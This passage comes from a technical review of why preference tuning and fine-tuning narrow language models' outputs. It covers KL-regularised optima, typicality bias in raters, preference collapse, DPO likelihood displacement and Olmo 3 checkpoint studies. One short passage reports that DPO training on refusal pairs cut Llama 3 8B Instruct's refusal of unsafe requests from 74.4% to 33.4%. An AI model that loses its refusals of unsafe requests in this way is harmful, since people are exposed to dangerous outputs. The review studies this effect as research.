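where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The advantages have the probabilities in front of them because the model produces common outcomes more often, so it also gets more updates from them.

Suppose soup and risotto are both correct, with a reward of 1, and tacos are wrong, with a reward of 0. Removing tacos alone would leave soup at 62.5% and risotto at 37.5%. Under the equation above, soup has reached about 78% and risotto 21% by the time tacos fall to 1%. When tacos are down to 0.1%, soup is at 90% and risotto below 10%. Almost no reward is left to gain, yet probability is still moving from risotto to soup. This shift slows as tacos disappear, because the advantages shrink, so the final gap depends on how long training continues.

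A common answer can even increase its lead over a better one. If soup scores 0.9, risotto 0 and tacos 1, the average reward is 0.65. Soup's term in the equation is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and tacos' term is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, so soup initially pulls further ahead. The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which is simpler than the theorem's result. Sinha and colleagues also write that the feedback operates when rewards are equal. In their equation, this requires at least one outcome with a lower reward, since otherwise every advantage is zero.

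With a KL penalty, the optimum is again π*, which keeps the reference model's probability ratio between equally good answers. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the pull towards common outcomes, but say that it needs careful tuning. When β is small, the penalty opposes this pull only weakly, which may be why the runs in the one-or-two task collapsed further than π* would.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, estimated from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. In the idealised model, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so soup and risotto would get 50% each. The researchers added this to GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others in its group, and trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. The share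 of valid answers the model found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

These are large effects, but the method needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. In free text, nearly every sampled answer is a different string, so each would have the same frequency and the correction would do nothing unless the answers were first grouped by meaning. Sinha and colleagues also say that the method doesn't directly apply to the usual form of PPO, which uses a learned value estimate.

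### Where DPO departs from the optimum

DPO has the same optimum in theory. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging it gives

R(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, which is how Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model from the loss. Minimising the DPO loss gives π* if raters behave as the formula assumes, the comparisons are unlimited and cover every answer, and the model can represent any distribution. The figures in the table above also apply to DPO.

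DPO and RLHF both only adjust a model relative to its reference. If an answer starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival and raters prefer it 60:40, it is still about 17 times rarer at the optimum for β = 0.1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods pursue different objectives when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, because π* may then favour it too. But the algebra above doesn't require π* to favour the answer that raters prefer, and the paper acknowledges that RLHF gives the same ranking in this case.

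Real preference data cause a more serious problem because they often contain just one judgement per pair, so the same answer wins every time. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so no finite gap minimises it. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as the motivation for IPO, a variant of DPO. When preferences are nearly certain, DPO overfits the data and effectively ignores the KL penalty. IPO instead trains the gap towards a fixed value, 1/(2β).

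When a model can't represent every distribution, DPO can lower the expected reward even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the outcome depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In an example from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO leaves the reference model unchanged while RLHF finds the best available solution, but the paper also gives a case in which RLHF does worse.

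The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. They reproduced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, and most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained.

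This displacement comes from how the model represents words internally. A DPO update pushes the model along the difference between the representations of the preferred and rejected answers. When the answers are "No" and "Never", the difference cancels the large part they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing and may match "Yes" better than "No". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar internal representations caused the most displacement.

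In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented this drop more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too, with preferred and rejected answers both becoming less likely.

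Displacement does not necessarily narrow the model's behaviour, because the probability can spread over many new answers or gather on one. In the refusal test, the model began to do things it had mostly refused to do. But displacement does make π* a poor guide to what a DPO-trained model will say, especially for answers that nobody compared.

### What the exact optimum leaves out

If the reference model gives an output a nonzero probability and the reward is finite, π* does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the objective itself causes collapse. The two papers define collapse differently. The proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, but risotto and tacos together still appear in fewer than one answer in a hundred at β = 0.02,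 and would practically never appear at β = 0.001.

A real model may also be unable to reach π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum approaches the base model with its invalid outputs removed and the rest in their original proportions. This would be ideal, but a neural network can memorise one valid output far more easily than it can learn the right proportions for all of them.

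Dymetman demonstrated this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output is valid if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible outputs are valid. But the model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so the reliable way to get a match is to repeat the same token three times. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and the effective number of outputs was about 1.2, compared with about 7 for the ideal distribution. A larger model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model, so the path of training matters here as well.

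Finite training can also leave a model more varied than π*, because a model whose training stops early may remain much closer to the reference. The formula implies that a large enough β should preserve the reference model's diversity, yet Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not restore it. The exact optimum is therefore a reason to expect narrowing when β is small and rewards differ, but it doesn't predict how much a particular model will narrow.

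The R(y) in the formula comes in practice from a reward model fitted to a limited number of judgements, and training amplifies that model's errors as strongly as real preferences. At β = 0.02, an error of 0.1 in soup's favour multiplies soup's probability relative to each other dish by 148, even if raters like all three equally. Random errors would make different models collapse onto different answers, whereas a bias shared by most raters would push them all towards the same ones.

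## How human judgements favour typical answers

Preference data can narrow the range of a model's outputs in two ways, even when the optimizer works perfectly. Raters may prefer text because it is familiar, and developers usually fit a single reward to the choices of people who disagree.

### Testing for typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and base it on findings in psychology: people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to take text that is easy to process as truer and better. Their model of the reward for an answer y is

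r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's true usefulness, π_ref(y) is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The base model's log-probability is a proxy for typicality, because pretraining trains the model to assign higher probability to common text. If α is zero, typicality has no effect on the reward.

They estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness scores, then tested whether the answer rated more helpful was also more likely under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about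 59% of the time instead of 50%. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Across five base models, the preferred answer had the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because they couldn't match these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

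### How the bias sharpens a model

Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)] / β)

Since exp(k log π) is π to the power k, the bias term merges with the reference model's probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The noise term cancels. With no bias, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from the rest to the likelier answers.

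Suppose soup, risotto and tacos are equally useful suggestions, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of dishes falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though all three are equally useful. The result is the same as sampling from the original probabilities at a temperature of one third.

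The formula uses the total log-probability of an answer, whereas the α measured on HelpSteer is based on the average per token. If all answers have N tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βN). For 200-token answers at β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives an exponent of about 1.03, rather than the 6.7 obtained by substituting α directly. But the total log-probabilities of long answers can differ by a hundred nats or more, so even an exponent slightly above 1 matters. At the optimum, the raters' odds of 1.42 for an answer one standard deviation more typical become 1.42 to the tenth power, a factor of about 33. The bias is therefore large enough to matter, although γ = 3 is an illustrative value rather than an estimate.

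The formula also assumes that the same model supplies both the measure of typicality and the reference for the KL penalty. In practice the reference is usually an SFT model, so the bias would shift it towards the base model's most probable answers as well as sharpen it. Sharpening alone never changes how answers rank by probability. In Ansari's random-number test, tuning changed which number some models gave most often, so something besides sharpening the base model must have contributed.

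### Is typical text also better text?

Log-probability reflects quality as well as typicality. Garbled sentences and contradictions are also improbable, and raters are right to mark them down. Answers matched for correctness still differ in clarity, organisation and fluency, so the measured α may partly reflect real quality that belongs in r_true. To that extent, the sharpening removes poor answers as well as unusual ones.

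In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had difficulty producing pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They generated the stories with Zephyr, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and measured predictability with a different base model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also made the writing worse. The researchers rated four of these pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which. They gave all the temperature-1.0 stories 5 out of 5, and the temperature-1.3 stories 2, 3, 4 and 4. The worst story is contradictory, with a river that appears on a map, has not existed for centuries, and is then missing from the map.

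They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. In the four pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories had breaks in logic and scored 1 and 2, but another scored 4.5 and beat its partner. Readers judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs, and more creative in six.

We can't estimate how much of α reflects quality from eight pairs, half of them deliberately extreme, but they make it plausible that a rater who prefers predictable text is often making a sensible choice. However, log-probability is a crude measure of quality. In the three stories that broke down most clearly, the high surprise did not fall mainly on the broken sentences. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters prefer likelier text among equally correct answers, though it is weaker evidence that they do so for no good reason.

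If tuned models acquired the human taste for typical answers, using them as raters could strengthen the bias with each generation. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that models acquire this taste when they asked successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Zephyr which of two stories was better. No tuned model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. But with only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

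### Fitting one reward to a split vote

Pooling can narrow a model even if no rater is biased. In the usual formulation, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, raters' choices are samples from the preferences of a whole population. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The reward model's loss depends only on the gap d between the two scores:

loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

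The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The reward model then correctly predicts that 60% of raters will choose A.

The distortion comes in the next step, because the RLHF optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model considers A and B equally likely, β = 1 reproduces the 60:40 split, while β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the probability. Other splits and values of β give:

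| Raters who prefer A | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.5 | A at β = 0.1 | A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last two columns are the realistic ones.

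Whether this does any harm depends on why the raters disagree, which the data usually don't record. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or differing values as well as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that forcing raters to choose hides the ones who are unsure. A 60:40 split could therefore come from two groups with firm views or from raters who hardly care. If the 40% are wrong about a fact, moving from 60% to 98% is an improvement, much like taking a majority vote, but if the choice is between two synonyms, the model almost stops using a good word.

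With three or more answers, pooling can also favour a compromise. Suppose 40% of raters rank soup first and tacos last, 40% rank tacos first and soup last, and 20% rank risotto first and split evenly between soup and tacos for second. Risotto then beats each of the other dishes 60:40, while soup and tacos tie. With a neutral reference model, risotto gets 97% of the probability at β = 0.1 and still gets 43% at β = 1, though only one rater in five likes it best. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival ranked below it and so rewards answers that few people dislike.

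Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference data would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the distortion. SFT differs because it trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers. When they fine-tuned four models on enough human survey responses, the models' diversity came close to that of the people surveyed.

### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

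Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority preference. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no KL penalty, the model that maximises reward gives that answer every time. Adding the usual penalty doesn't restore the 51–49 split, even with a perfect reward model, because the optimum also depends on the reference model's odds. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B 99% of the probability, the trained model gives A, the majority's preference, only 1.5% at β = 1.

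"Preference collapse" now refers to three situations. Xiao and colleagues mainly discuss lopsided reference models, and they treat amplification at small β in an appendix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the term for training with no KL penalty. The same formula covers all three cases, but the remedies differ because raising β helps with amplification but makes an unwanted bias in the reference model harder to overcome.

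Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B by drawing two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the imbalance comes from differences in length, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and two answers that express the same opinion can be just as unequal, so the finding doesn't show how often an opinion disappears.

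Their correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

average reward + H(π)

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, so a reward gap of 0.41 between two answers produces a 60:40 split regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns them. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other regulariser has this property, apart from versions with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

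Removing the reference model also makes the text less natural. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options per token) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are so many meaningless strings. A nonsensical answer that scores 10 points below a sensible one gets only about 1/22,000 of its probability, but there are far more than 22,000 nonsensical strings for every sensible answer, so nonsense is more likely overall.

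Their practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. They measured how far the trained model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. The divergence was 29% lower on Llama 2 7B and 41% lower on OPT-1.3B than with ordinary RLHF. These are the best results for each model; with the rewards scaled for β = 0.1, the improvement on Llama was 13%. Because the comparison is with the reward model, it doesn't test agreement with people.

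The reported entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF in every setting, which is odd for a method built on entropy. In the best-known comparison, on Llama, it fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Values this low are probably averages per token, in which case the entropy of whole answers may have risen. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a related problem in which a model can raise its entropy bonus just by writing more.

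Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two things that the KL penalty combines. One part of the penalty rewards entropy, and the other keeps answers likely under the reference model. Writing τ for the weight on entropy and leaving β as the weight on the reference model, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) exp(r(y)/τ)

Setting τ = β gives ordinary RLHF. At τ = 1, a 60:40 split among raters stays 60:40 if the reference model is neutral. Adjusting τ could also counter typicality bias. With the biased reward above, the exponent on π_ref becomes (α + β)/τ, so setting τ = α + β would exactly cancel the extra sharpening.

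In tests with Mistral 7B and β = 0.1, this method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature of a DPO model. But quality fell as τ increased, so the best results came from values of τ between β and 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason for the fall in quality. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset the researchers used, and reproducing random errors in proportion is not useful.

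Other researchers have questioned whether pairwise choices are enough to recover a population's preferences. In the dinner example, the comparisons alone can't show that only 20% of raters rank risotto first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pairwise comparisons to infer the ways the population could be split into groups, then construct a model that represents the groups proportionally. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that methods that train a model to win pairwise contests between answers can't exactly match preferences if the payoff is a smooth function of those preferences.

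## Which stage of training narrows language models

There are good theoretical reasons to expect preference tuning to narrow a model, but they don't establish how large the effect is or how much variety SFT has already removed.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran the first controlled comparison. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and applied RLHF with PPO and a β of 0.05. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the SFT and RLHF models, at a temperature of 1.

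Per-prompt diversity was the average variety within each batch of 16. Across-prompt diversity was the variety among 500 summaries, one of each post.

RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of a model's outputs for the same prompt, in both wording and meaning. Diversity across prompts fell much less, but even a small fall means that the model's summaries of unrelated posts had become more alike, as they would if it had picked up a house style. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same pattern at five sizes.

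Kirk and colleagues also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 rated these summaries above the RLHF model's, yet they were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's. Selecting for high reward scores therefore doesn't by itself explain the loss of variety across prompts. The two methods may still differ only in how strongly they favour high-scoring answers, since picking the best of 16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

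The contradiction-based measure showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models, either per prompt or across prompts. Initial tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures suit short texts better than the long answers typical of that task, and that the RLHF models' longer answers further confused the comparison. Another possible reason is that the SFT model for instruction following was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it may already have lost some diversity before its own RLHF began.

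Raising the KL penalty coefficient β didn't help either. It lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also lowered per-prompt diversity, whereas the exact optimum implies that diversity should rise.

### Disagreement about the stage

Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT model, so their comparison can't show how much variety SFT had removed. Later studies looked at more of the pipeline but reached conflicting conclusions. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how each step of a typical pipeline changes diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the literature, that study traced the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while Peeperkorn and colleagues traced the loss in storytelling to DPO.

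On reasoning tasks, SFT appears to be the stage that narrows models. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k for larger k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. The model was converging on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. This helps when the answer is right, but makes further attempts nearly useless when it is wrong.

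West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models did better than aligned ones on tasks that reward unpredictability: random number generation, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and original creative writing. Aligned models favoured the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions. Models with better scores on common benchmarks also tended to do worse on these tasks. However, comparing base models with finished ones can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

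OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released intermediate checkpoints. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor of these checkpoints on story writing and found that the stage with the larger drop differed between the two model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

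*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested preregistered predictions on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It drew ten answers to each of 300 prompts at every stage of training and measured how hard each answer was for a language model to predict from the earlier ones. Average diversity fell by a statistically significant amount at SFT, again at preference tuning with DPO, and again at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. How much SFT and preference tuning each contribute to the narrowing depends on the measure and the model.

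### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In the most detailed study of this question, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model, on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

One of the 13 versions is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three branches. The Think models produce a chain of reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both branches went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the researchers tested a checkpoint after each stage. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each with a different kind of reward or length of training. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning and compared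 only the final answers.

The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT appears to account for nearly all the narrowing in Think, but it widened the model's range in Instruct. The Instruct row is misleading because it seems to attribute more than half of the narrowing to SFT. That branch started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model itself. A second round of SFT, on the Instruct data, raised this to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39%, removing almost all of that gain.

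The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct branch, DPO removed 63 points on a test of predicting what programs do and 53 on news summaries, but it added 21 on grade-school maths, where reinforcement learning then removed 37. DPO had much less effect on stories, chat requests and contested questions. The average distance between stories about the same prompt was 0.54 in the base model, 0.28 after Instruct's SFT, 0.23 after DPO and 0.20 at the end, so most of this model's loss of variety in stories happened before DPO.

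The sampling temperature did not cause the gap either. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1. Using the base model's recommended settings would have raised its semantic diversity, so the main comparison, if anything, understates the loss. Its diversity differed by only 11% between the two settings, compared with the 62% lost in Think's SFT.

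The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity partly because training changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a language-model judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. But smaller changes don't fully explain the result, because one RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, went from solving under 2% of a set of programming problems to about 67% with no loss of semantic diversity among its answers. That diversity count includes failed programs, however. The kind of reward also mattered. On average, the model trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one trained on code kept 88%.

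### Data or method

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues therefore argue that the composition of the training data helps determine when the loss occurs. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so a model that learns perfectly from two similar sources will be narrow. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After SFT, Instruct was more varied than Think on 13 of the 15 tasks.

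*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) provides support from a separate experiment, in which fine-tuning on synthetic data from a wider range of sources preserved more of a model's output distribution and more diversity in its text.

Still, the two branches of Olmo 3 differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and Instruct had a different starting point. Retraining a narrow model on almost any new material might make its answers more varied again. The teachers that the study names for Instruct are also all OpenAI models, so the contrast between narrow and broad sources is weaker than it sounds. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data. They did rule out one alternative explanation, because switching off Think's reasoning at test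 time did not raise its diversity.

DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and only 4 from Think, partly because Think had less to lose. It also removed a larger share of what remained, 37% for Instruct and 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a collapsed model the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already says, so DPO has little contrast to learn from. That would make sense if the model had written both answers. But other models wrote many of Olmo 3's pairs, including the Qwen pairs in which model size, rather than a judgement, decided the preferred answer. Those answers don't become more alike when the model in training becomes narrower.

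Better data may only delay the loss of diversity, since Think and Instruct ended up almost equally diverse. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different ones, compared with about 1.8 for either finished model. Removing wrong answers accounts for some of this drop, and its share varies by task.

### DPO, PPO and their relatives

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* comes closer to separating the effects of data and method, because it applied several methods to the same data and then changed the data. It used Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of measurement as Kirk and colleagues, with 16 summaries of each of 500 texts.

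The first set of models learned from Reddit summaries and human preferences between them. PPO lowered semantic diversity from 0.46 to 0.21. Diversity was 0.24 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. The imitation term may have kept ORPO's results closer to those of SFT.

For the second set, the researchers had a larger model write summaries of news articles and labelled each one as preferred to the article's original summary. They used this data for both SFT and preference tuning. Semantic diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 with DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled as good or bad instead of from pairs. It was 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO.

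Changing the data therefore removed about two-thirds of DPO's remaining diversity and made almost no difference to PPO. A likely reason is that DPO, ORPO and KTO train on a fixed collection of texts, which here contained the larger model's habits, while PPO and GRPO train on answers written by the model being trained. One such habit, the stock opening "The article discusses", appeared in about 10% of the summaries from models trained on the synthetic data, almost exactly the larger model's own rate of 10.5%. It appeared in about 0.2% of human summaries and of summaries from models trained on the Reddit data.

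The extra variety did not lower quality, at least as another language model judged it. On news articles, GRPO's summaries were more than three times as varied as DPO's, and the judge chose them over the original summaries 80% of the time, compared with 79% for DPO's.

The study concludes that online methods (those that train on the model's own fresh answers) preserve diversity. Its figures support this for the synthetic data but not for the human data, where PPO did slightly worse than DPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also found little difference between PPO and DPO in a public set of checkpoints. The branching factor was 2.35 after SFT, and DPO lowered it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO over several rounds, lowered it less. Over 20 tokens, the drop from 2.35 to 2.17 reduces the effective number of answers by about 80%.

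These comparisons cover one or two moderately sized models and test semantic diversity only on summarisation. They still show that DPO does not always narrow a model more than PPO does.

### The chat template as a trigger

A tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that this template lowers diversity. They gave five tuned models the same requests both in the full template and as bare instructions, without changing the models' weights. Across nine tasks, the bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For five-sentence stories, the semantic diversity of Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news items, the templated prompt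 produced mostly science news, while the bare one also produced news about sport, health and politics.

Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout raised diversity only a little. Plain-text labels for "user" and "assistant" still left diversity well below that of the bare instruction. With the full template, the model's entropy was also lower from early in the answer. Any sign of a conversation seems to switch the model to a narrower way of writing.

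This effect doesn't require preference tuning. One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had only been through SFT, and removing the chat template still raised its diversity on the same story task from 0.39 to 0.56. SFT alone was evidently enough to link the chat format with a narrower range of answers.

Removing the template adds variety but can also make answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on templated examples and tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 39% to 24%, and a reward model scored the answers lower, so some of the extra variety must consist of worse answers. But much of the decline seems to come from the mismatch with training. A model fine-tuned on the same examples without a template scored 44% on the maths test and was more varied than the templated model in most tasks.

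The template can therefore account for part of a measured gap between base and tuned models, as it may have in Ansari's random-number test. But it has this effect only because of training, so it is more a trigger for the narrowing than a separate cause.

### Settling on a topic before writing

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found evidence that tuned models narrow their answers all at once, by fixing the subject at the start, rather than gradually, by preferring common words at each step. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and drew 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. For all eight requests, the tuned model named fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the answers.

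Concentrated answers don't prove that the choice is made in advance, so G. and Lindsey also forced the model away from its likely answer. They started the answer themselves, with words such as "Haggis is", and measured the model's uncertainty over the rest. The tuned model's uncertainty was higher when these words followed the open request than when they followed a specific request for haggis. The base model showed the opposite difference, as one would expect if the choice was still open until the opening words settled it.

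A further experiment altered the tuned model's internal data. While processing a prompt, a language model stores data for each token and uses it when writing later tokens. The researchers had the model answer an open request, then replaced its stored data for that request with data from a specific one, such as the request for haggis. When asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, the model now wrongly answered yes. This happened for all eight topics, for at least one timing of the swap. The model appears to have compared its answer with an intended topic held in the data for the user's message. This is fairly direct evidence that the tuned model represents an intended topic before it starts writing its answer.

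It would also explain why raising the temperature or varying the wording sometimes barely increases the variety of ideas. If the subject is nearly fixed before the first token, randomness at later steps mainly changes how the model talks about it.

G. and Lindsey traced a related effect through the stages of training in Olmo 3 32B, though they didn't trace this topic choice itself. The effect is that tuned models are more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing text by other models. The base model showed essentially no difference. After SFT, the difference appeared only when the text was formatted as the assistant's turn. After DPO, it appeared without that format too, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards widened it. So DPO may spread the narrower mode beyond the chat format in which SFT established it. If this is generally true, dropping the chat template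 should help an SFT-only model most. But in all three of Yun and colleagues' story tasks, the SFT-only Tülu model gained the least in proportion. The five models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

### How much belongs to preference tuning

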